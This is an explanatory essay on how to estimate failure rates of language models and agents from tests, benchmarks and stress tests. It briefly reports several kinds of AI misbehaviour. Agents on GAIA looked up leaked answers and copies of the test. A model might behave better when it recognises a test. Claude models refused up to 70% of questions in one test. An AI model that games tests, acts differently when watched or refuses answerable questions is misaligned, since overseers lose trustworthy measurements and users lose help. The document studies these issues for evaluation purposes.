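The formula (1 − p)ⁿ holds only if the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues ensured this by running each test question in a fresh session, and they intend the method for models used the same way. Software engineers have long assumed the same of systems that reset between uses.

An agent usually doesn't reset between tasks. It keeps notes, changes files and reads them again later, so a mistake in one task can cause failures in later ones. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them on average. If the failures are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting through a day without one. Now suppose that on one day in 100 it saves a wrong instruction in the morning and fails at everything until someone clears its memory that night. The average failure rate is still 1% if the other 99 days have no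 failures. A tester who tried the agent for one day would see either no failures or 100, and either result would amount to one independent observation rather than 100.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to find out how much a retained history matters by asking a model 300 BoolQ questions in a single session, which built up about 200 kilobytes of text. They then raised the assumed success rate on BoolQ from 91.5% to 94% and 94.5%, to represent the effect of memory, and found that the estimates for the whole model shifted smoothly. This shows how the estimates respond when memory changes the average success rate, but it does not cover failures that come in clusters, which are the main danger with agents.

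One remedy comes from the nuclear industry, where a reactor's protection system receives a continuous stream of related sensor readings. Engineers treat a whole sequence of readings as one trial that either succeeds or fails. A firm could treat an agent's entire session the same way. The outcomes would be close to independent again if the agent really started afresh each session, but the firm would have far fewer of them. The firm could instead model the agent as moving between hidden states, such as one with sound notes and one with corrupted notes, each with its own failure rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest this model as a future extension.

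### How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose a firm needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and the model passes every test. How many tests are enough? If the true rate were exactly p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a model which only just misses the requirement would rarely pass:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

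Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. An engineer can therefore divide 3 by the failure rate to get the number of tests:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

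These numbers are minimums. If one test fails, the firm needs about 4,740 tests rather than 2,995 to support the same claim. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half what the firm allows, has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. Some methods reduce the number of tests by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures, but the tester then has to convert the result into a failure rate for ordinary use.

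Only independent trials count, which makes it harder to bound an agent's failure rate. If a firm treats each week of an agent's work as one trial, a year without failure shows only that the agent fails in fewer than 5.6% of weeks.

Butler and Finelli considered requirements for aircraft software, where engineers may want the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight to be one in a billion. The average time between failures would then be about 10 billion hours, so an engineer running one copy would wait over a million years to see one. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement is faster but still takes far too long. For the program whose failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08%, the same trend would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude that nobody can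 establish such low rates by statistical testing, except for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the same requirement would take 1.3 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a test without failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The same reasoning applies approximately to a language model. After 3,000 successful conversations, there is a 91% chance that the next 300 will all succeed, but only a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will. A person can be confident about a period much longer than the test only if they had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

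Combining two systems helps less when they fail on the same inputs, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult ones. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of cases, and harm occurs only when both fail on the same case. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that 5% of cases are hard, and that each model independently fails in 20% of the hard cases and never in the others. Each still fails in 1% of cases overall, but both fail in 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2% of cases, twenty times as often as if their failures were independent across all cases.

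Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that longer tests shift the doubt to other questions, including whether the test equipment and the grading are trustworthy. They also correct readers who thought the earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit. The reliability that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

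Grading a language model's answers accurately is a serious difficulty. If the grader misses half of all failures, a clean run of 3,000 tests is evidence for a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. If the grader wrongly rejects one good answer in 1,000, it will probably report at least one failure in the run even if the model is perfect. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, no number of clean tests puts a limit on its failure rate in use.

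Most firms don't need the reliability of an aircraft. But to show a failure rate of even 1 in 100,000, Firm 1 would need to grade 300,000 conversations and find no failures, thirty times the 10,000 in the earlier example. Littlewood and Strigini suggest arranging a system's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such a low rate. They mention British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A billing service could follow their suggestion by having a person approve every large refund.

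### A failure profile as prior evidence

If a firm can't test enough by itself, a general failure profile might supply the grounds for confidence that it lacks. Suppose a developer's general tests of a model produce 20 failures in 1,000 runs, a rate of 2%. The firm's own tests produce 10 failures in 200, a rate of 5%. The firm can combine them by counting each general test as a fraction w of a local one:

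estimated failure rate = (20w + 10) ÷ (1,000w + 200)

| Weight on the general tests (w) | They count as | Combined result | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 local tests | 30 failures in 1,200 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 50 local tests | 11 failures in 250 | 4.4% |
| 0% | nothing | 10 failures in 200 | 5.0% |

A firm that can tolerate failures in 3% of conversations would accept the model at full weight and reject it at a weight of 5%. The theory doesn't determine which weight is right. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same problem when they asked how far a good record with earlier software should count in favour of a new product. They found that no convincing measure existed of how similar two products are, which an engineer would need to answer the question. Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a developer's last eight products all met their targets and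 we know nothing else, the chance that the ninth will do so is 90%.

The firm can use its own results to detect a weight that is too high. If the model's true failure rate were the same in both sets of tests, 10 or more of the 30 failures would fall among the 200 local tests only about 2% of the time, so full weight looks wrong here. With less local data, the firm couldn't tell. One failure in 20 local tests is also a rate of 5%, but a model with a true rate of 2% would fail at least once in 20 tests a third of the time. So the firm can check the weight well only after many local tests, when it has less need of the general ones.

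HIP-LLM's strength ν works much like the weight, and the method partly infers ν from the data. If a model's success rates are similar across the tested subdomains, each subdomain's estimate draws more on the others. But similar results across a developer's own test sets don't show that a customer's work will give similar results. An assessor still has to judge that separately, because none of those tests included the customer's prompts, documents or tools.

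The choice of weight matters less if the firm first corrects for known differences. If the developer reports failures by category, the firm can apply its own operational profile to them. Suppose this raises the general rate from 2% to 4.5% because the firm gets more hard cases than the developer tested. The combined estimate is then 4.6% at full weight and 4.9% at a weight of 5%, and the firm's decision is the same either way. The weight now only has to account for differences the categories miss, such as the effect of the firm's system prompt.

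General tests are most useful for rare failures, where they can save a lot of work even if each counts for only a small fraction of a local test. At a weight of 5%, 60,000 general tests without a failure count as 3,000 local ones, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A developer can run 60,000 tests far more easily than each of its customers can run 3,000. But the saving is real only if the weight is right, and a few hundred local tests are too few to reveal a local failure rate of 1 in 500.

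### Whether safety can be a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety make sense only once someone has specified the context in which people will use it, so tests of the model alone cannot answer them. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lead people to harmful websites. A phishing email may just remind someone of a deadline and ask them to click a link. The harm comes from the website, which is not part of the model's input, and an honest colleague could send the same text. A developer therefore could not stop the model from writing phishing emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

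They make the same argument about biological weapons, since someone building one would mostly ask ordinary questions about biology. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

The argument is strong for misuse because no grader could tell a failure from a success by reading only the model's input and output. But most failures at a billing service don't depend on what the customer meant to do with the answer. A grader with the payment records can tell whether the model was wrong to say that a dispute is over. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their claim applies less strongly to accidents and several other kinds of failure, and that studying models makes sense for harm from wrong answers, such as bad legal or medical advice. They also allow exceptions within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone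 does with them.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or how people deploy it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This concerns where to fix problems and leaves open whether measuring the model can help predict failures in a particular application.

Software reliability theory suggests that a model's failure rate under stated conditions can be a property of the model even if its overall failure rate is not. A chip's cross section varies with particle energy, but its value at each energy is still a fact about the chip. Similarly, a model might fail in 35% of payment disputes when it has a certain system prompt and no access to payment records. That would be true whichever firm used the model, and a firm where payment disputes make up a different share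 of cases could still use the figure.

The reply works only if the conditions are few enough to be practical. If they include the full text of the input, every model has a definite failure rate for each input, but the profile would need a row for every possible input. If they are only broad categories such as "coding" or "reading comprehension", a developer can measure the rates easily, but another user's coding tasks may be quite different. The theory doesn't guarantee that any level of detail in between gives rates that are both practical to measure and stable across users. Researchers have to find out whether one exists by testing models, and they can start by checking whether a model's failures on one test set predict its failures on another.

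## Evidence from fixed test sets: whether a model has a stable failure profile

A developer who wants to publish a failure profile will probably start with benchmarks, because they already exist and others can repeat them. If a model's profile is stable, its results on some benchmarks should predict how often and in what ways it will fail on others.

### What a benchmark score can claim

Suppose a model answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly. We could treat its score of 80% as its accuracy on those 200 questions, or as an estimate of its accuracy on all the similar questions that the benchmark's makers might have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

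The best estimate of both is 80%, but they are not equally certain. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, a single run settles its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 74% to 86%, with 95% confidence, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Asking each question several times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the model's own randomness:

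variance of the estimated benchmark accuracy = W ÷ (K × m)

variance of the estimated generalized accuracy = (B + W ÷ K) ÷ m

Here m is the number of questions and K is the number of runs per question. W measures how much results vary between runs of the same question, and B measures how much the success rate varies between questions. A thousand runs per question would make W ÷ K tiny but wouldn't change B ÷ m, which only more questions can reduce.

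Evaluators often don't state which accuracy they mean, according to the summary in NIST's *New Report*. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who then picks the higher scorer may be relying on a difference that comes only from which questions the benchmark happened to include.

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this method places every model's ability and every question's difficulty on one scale:

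log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 38% chance at difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, so it can estimate how the model would do on questions outside the test set. This simple form has no interaction between model and question, so a question that is harder than another for one model is harder for every model. A single number, the model's ability, would then be enough to describe its failure profile.

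The NIST team tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but more precise, though they required extra assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. If the same is true of billing questions, Firm 2's staff can't reliably predict where the model will fail from their own sense of which questions are hard.

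The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. Models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. In "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, their results on each question were fairly consistent, but success rates varied a lot from question to question. In "Formal Fallacies", where the model decides whether an argument is valid, success rates varied less between questions, and results on each question were less consistent. A firm whose work resembled the table problems could identify the questions that models often fail and send them to a person. Doing so would help much less with work that resembled the fallacies, because the failures are spread over more of the questions.

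Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Firm 1 can use it to predict how a model would do on more GPQA questions, but not how the model would handle a customer's letter about a disputed payment.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a much fuller profile. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures are dangerous, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

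| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory (distribution) | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory (sequence) | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resource | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
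| | Environment | How much remains when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How much remains when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close each stated confidence is to the actual outcome |
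| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

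The formula for outcome consistency is

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if three agree. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score. Prompt robustness is a ratio:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1

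An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85, the second accuracy divided by the first. This ratio compares only totals, so if rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the score is still 1. A firm that gave the agent only one kind of task might still see a large change.

Rabanser and colleagues want these metrics to be independent of accuracy, and they largely are. An agent that always succeeds at the same 80% of tasks has an outcome consistency of 1. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task would score 0.36 over many runs, or about 0.49 on average over five, because a few runs often agree by luck. But 0.36 is the lowest score an agent with 80% accuracy can have in the long run. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy, so a very accurate agent has to be consistent. The researchers accept that a perfect agent would be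 perfectly reliable, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The researchers applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors that depend on how busy a server is.

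They also reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They made tools fail in 20% of calls and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as giving access to an account without verifying the customer's identity.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some were much more sensitive to rewording than others. On τ-bench, newer models broke fewer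 rules, but the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. Firms 1 and 2 would want to know this, and they could not learn it from an average score.

In the earlier results for 14 models, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%, but the formula mistakenly gave a task zero unless all of its runs agreed. The researchers have since corrected it, and scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now range from 55% to 87%. Two agents with accuracies of about 50% scored 55% and 67%, so consistency adds information beyond accuracy. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scored 80% for consistency, largely because it kept failing at the same tasks.

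### One agent's results on two benchmarks

For a general failure profile, what matters most is whether the same model gets similar scores on both benchmarks. Often it doesn't:

| | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability of newer models | Moderately better | Barely better |
| Reworded instructions | Little effect on most leading models | Large drops for several models |
| Cost and effort | Steadier between runs | Vary widely between runs |
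| Calibration | All agents overconfident | Better, with one model underconfident |
| Discrimination | Close to chance for most models, but improving | Modest for most models, and not improving |

The underconfident model on GAIA is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. A firm that saw only the GAIA results might trust the model more than its stated confidence suggests, but according to the τ-bench results, that would be a mistake in customer service.

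Rabanser and colleagues attribute the effect of rewording to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has a limited set of valid actions, so a slight misreading of the request usually leads to the same action. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may start a different web search, and each later step can take it further from the answer. If this is right, prompt robustness depends partly on the task, so a developer can't measure it once for all applications.

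The evidence has limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The agents used a different scaffold for each benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results between the two comes from the tasks. The τ-bench results rest on just 26 tasks. With that few, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a small difference between one model's two profiles could be chance. Patterns that recur across many models are less likely to be chance. The judging model may make mistakes, other researchers might choose other metrics, and turning off random word choice may make agents look more reliable than they would be at their most accurate settings.

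One part of the profile did carry over, but only between the GAIA benchmark's three difficulty levels. Models that coped well with failing tools and changed formats on easy tasks tended to do so on hard ones. The researchers suggest that this kind of robustness may depend more on a model's design or training than on the task. But most models score close to 1 on both robustness metrics, so they differ little, and the faults in the test were simpler than many that occur in practice.

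The scores that Rabanser and colleagues report are a temporary substitute for the classical measure of reliability, the probability of working without failure. The researchers don't claim to have measured that probability. They argue that nobody can yet calculate it for a general agent, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks the agent will receive or under what conditions it will work. Firm 1 could settle these questions itself for a billing service.

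### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

The 26 tasks from τ-bench are those left from a set of 50 airline tasks after the removal of 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set and the clean one. With the faulty tasks removed, accuracy rose for all the models, and predictability and safety rose for almost all of them. Consistency and robustness did not reliably change.

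An extreme example shows why answer-key errors affect the metrics differently. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks every time and reports 95% confidence, but the answer key is wrong for 24 of them. Its measured accuracy is 52%, so it looks overconfident by 43 percentage points. Its outcome consistency is still perfect because the grader wrongly fails the same 24 tasks in every run, so a developer who looks only at consistency would not notice the errors. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by members of the same group, recommends that NIST warn evaluators about this.

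GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could sometimes find the answers. The researchers inspected their scaffold and found that the folder with a task's input also held the correct answer, and that some file paths included the benchmark's name. Many agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the test. The researchers closed these loopholes. They also found that a missing software component had made the agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. A failure profile from that version would have shown a weakness with spreadsheets caused by the missing component rather than the models.

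### Rating what each question demands

Cross sections carry over from one radiation environment to another because engineers can describe every particle on a physical scale. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to build similar scales for questions. They rate what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A further measure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

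GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used the written rules for these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with their consensus. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

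They use these ratings to explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small model called DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B took four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% |

The model's abilities in three kinds of reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands 2 or less on each, while OlymMATH Hard often demands 4 or 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but it also requires scientific knowledge, and the model did slightly worse on it. This is a problem for any method that gives each model a single ability, because a model with more knowledge and weaker reasoning could easily do better on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy.

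The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The questions in MedCalcBench, which its makers describe as a test of medical calculation, differ mostly in how much attention they require. A hospital that used it to choose a model for calculating doses might learn mainly how well each model picks out details from a long text.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict, from a question's ratings alone, the model's chance of answering correctly. They measured these predictions in the same way as discrimination, by pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong and checking how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would achieve this in 50% of pairs. They also tested a language model that they had trained to make predictions from the question's text.

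| Questions to predict | From the ratings | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 81% | 79% |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 75% | 69% |

On unfamiliar benchmarks, the chances of success predicted from the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average. This is the best evidence that models have traits that carry over, but it also suggests that predictions get worse as the work becomes less familiar. The decline was larger for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and more closely resemble today's leading models. In the 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, the result on unfamiliar benchmarks was 83% for GPT-4o and 71% for o1, an early reasoning model. They blame the decline on a shortage of very difficult questions and on gaps in the combinations of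 demands in their 20 benchmarks. They expect better coverage to remove most of the decline, but they have not yet shown this.

Other researchers have used statistical methods to infer general traits from benchmark scores. One analysis found three underlying abilities, another found one, and a third found two. The ADeLe Team, which developed the demand scales, attributes the disagreement to differences in which models and benchmarks each analysis included. If every model in a sample is equally good at something, no statistical method can detect that ability from the differences between them. Scales defined in advance avoid this problem, though someone still has to choose the right ones.

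At least one follow-up, *Scales++* (2025), uses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of test questions, so that evaluations take less computing power. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version, and asks other researchers to help extend it. The ratings describe a question but not the system prompt, documents or tools around it, so a developer would have to add those before using the scales for a billing service.

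### Whether agents have a half-life

A simpler idea is that the length of a task tells us most of what we need to know. The evaluation group METR summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant rate of failure explains METR's data well. For every minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The horizon h is then the agent's half-life:

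chance of success at a task of length t = 2^(−t ÷ h)

If an agent's half-life is one hour, it succeeds at 89% of ten-minute tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks that take a person less than a minute. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Forethought's web version of the paper, Ord suggests that this pattern could arise because a task may consist of many steps, each of which could end the attempt. If the rule held for all kinds of work, a developer could publish the agent's half-life, and a firm could estimate the failure rate at its own tasks from how long they take a person.

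In 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which adds a second number, κ:

chance of success = 2^(−(t ÷ h)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's rule. If κ is below 1, the rate of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports. These are the success rates for a horizon of one hour:

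| | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 (Ord's rule) | 98.9% | 89% | 50% | 6% |
| κ = 0.9 | 98.3% | 87% | 50% | 9% |
| κ = 0.6 | 94.2% | 79% | 50% | 20% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the hazard rate was probably not constant. This makes a large difference on short tasks. For agents with the same horizon, the failure rate on one-minute tasks is 1.1% if κ is 1 (a constant rate) and 5.8%, about five times as high, if κ is 0.6. A firm whose staff take a minute to answer a typical letter couldn't work out an agent's failure rate on those letters from its horizon alone.

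Even the right curve can have more than one explanation. Suppose an agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. The agent succeeds at 55% of one-hour tasks overall. If its failure rate were constant, it would succeed at 9% of four-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 25%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind. The failure rate appears to fall over time even though it never changes within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* states the problem precisely. A curve fitted across many tasks cannot distinguish an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish the two.

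If the mixture explains the curve, a firm needs to know which kind of task it has, and the horizon depends on the operational profile as much as any other average does. A billing service, for example, might have only tasks with the shorter half-life.

### Whether one kind of reliability implies another

A developer could save even more work if a model that did well on one reliability metric also did well on the rest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, funded a study of this question by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. The laboratory evaluated more than 500 models that classify medical scans, satellite photographs or images of animals. It measured their accuracy on images like those in training and on slightly different ones, their ability to recognise images of an entirely different sort, their calibration, and their resistance to images altered to fool them.

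Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five measured properties. For example, training on slightly edited copies of the images improved performance on slightly different images but had no clear effect on calibration. The team concluded that unmeasured properties, including real-world performance, might not improve either.

Pre-training was an exception. Models first trained on a large general dataset did better on the reliability metrics but were slightly less accurate on familiar images. This result comes from comparing models with and without pre-training. All modern language models are pre-trained, so it is little help in predicting how two of them will differ.

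The results for agents suggest that language models' reliability isn't a single trait either. One agent on the Princeton leaderboard scores 0.72 for consistency and 0.82 for predictability, while another scores 0.76 and 0.59. Calibration has improved much more than consistency in newer models. A high score for one kind of reliability is therefore weak evidence of a high score for another, even on the same tasks.

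### What a firm could predict from a developer's tests

A profile from benchmarks is more useful for finding risky cases than for estimating a failure rate. Suppose Firm 1 has a program like the one Zhou and colleagues trained, and its staff check the 2,000 conversations out of 10,000 that the program scores as riskiest. The model fails in 56 of the 10,000. If the program ranks pairs correctly 75% of the time, as on unfamiliar benchmarks, the staff would see about 30 of the failures. At 84%, as on familiar tasks, they would see about 40. In a random 2,000 conversations, they would see about 11. These estimates assume the risk scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. The program would be worth having even if Firm 1's work were quite different from the benchmarks, provided it still ranked conversations about this well on the firm's own prompts and documents.

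The failure rate is harder to predict. An average prediction error of 4 percentage points is tolerable when a model fails at a third of its tasks, but it would make the prediction useless for Firm 1, whose failure rate is 0.56%. To predict a rate this low, the firm needs results from tasks very similar to its own.

The comparison of GAIA and τ-bench also suggests that developers should report reliability separately for each kind of task, because an overall score would not show when a model is underconfident on one kind and overconfident on another.

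Benchmarks of ordinary size also miss rare failures. Running GAIA's 165 tasks five times each gives 825 runs per model, but ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 runs without a failure. If a failure happens only with an input that none of the 165 tasks contains, repeating those tasks won't reveal it.

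## Evidence from stress tests and searches for rare failures

An input that triggers a rare failure might appear only once in hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations, so testers use stress tests to find such failures sooner. They might send requests the model should refuse, give an agent a tempting shortcut, or make the model's word choice more random.

The results can show a developer how a model fails, even if nobody knows how often it will fail in use. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models avoided false statements in one test by refusing up to 70% of the questions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A firm that needs answers would want to know about this tendency, even if the refusal rate differed among its own customers.

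Stress tests are also useful for comparing models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. The comparison is fair if both models took the same tests under the same conditions, even if the failure rate in the tests differs from the rate in ordinary work. OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that their joint tests were artificial and might not reflect real use.

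### Why heat tests convert and hard prompts don't

Hardware engineers can get more out of a stress test, because they can often convert its result into a failure rate for normal use. Many parts of a chip wear out through processes that run faster when the chip is hot. The Arrhenius equation, which chemists use to describe how reactions speed up with temperature, tells engineers how much faster:

acceleration factor = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_test)]

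T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins. E is the energy barrier of the process that wears the part out, and k is a physical constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. A 1,000-hour test, which takes about six weeks, then represents nearly nine years of use. Engineers call this accelerated life testing, and they have similar formulas for high voltage.

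The conversion works only if the engineers have identified the right process. If E is really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is 22, and the same test represents only two and a half years. If the heat melts a part that would never melt in use, the formula doesn't apply.

Nobody knows a comparable law for difficult prompts. Suppose a tester writes 500 tricky billing questions and a model fails on 10% of them. To turn this into a failure rate for Firm 1, the tester would have to know how often Firm 1's customers write questions this tricky, and there is no unit for trickiness as there is for temperature. The tester also picked the questions because they seemed likely to cause failures. With another week of work, the tester might have found 500 questions with a failure rate of 40% for the same model and customers.

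Language models do have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random their choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the word it considers most likely. For a single choice between two words, the setting even follows an exact law:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1 ÷ T)

If a wrong word has a 1% chance at temperature 1, it has a 9% chance at temperature 2 and a 0.01% chance at temperature 0.5. But a whole answer contains many words, and each one changes the probabilities of the words after it, so no known formula converts the failure rate of whole answers from one temperature to another.

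### Sending the same prompt many times

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows the idea of accelerated testing from electronics. The tester sends a model the same prompt many times, at one or more temperatures, and counts the failures. Safety benchmarks usually run each prompt between one and three times, which is too few to catch a prompt that fails only occasionally:

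| Failure rate on the prompt | Chance of seeing a failure in 3 runs | In 20 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% |

Broadwater used about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations. Broadwater ran each prompt on four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B), 100 times per model at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

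The failure rates depended heavily on what counted as a failure. These are the results for two of the models at temperature 0:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Those, plus answers that don't clearly refuse a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of those, plus incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

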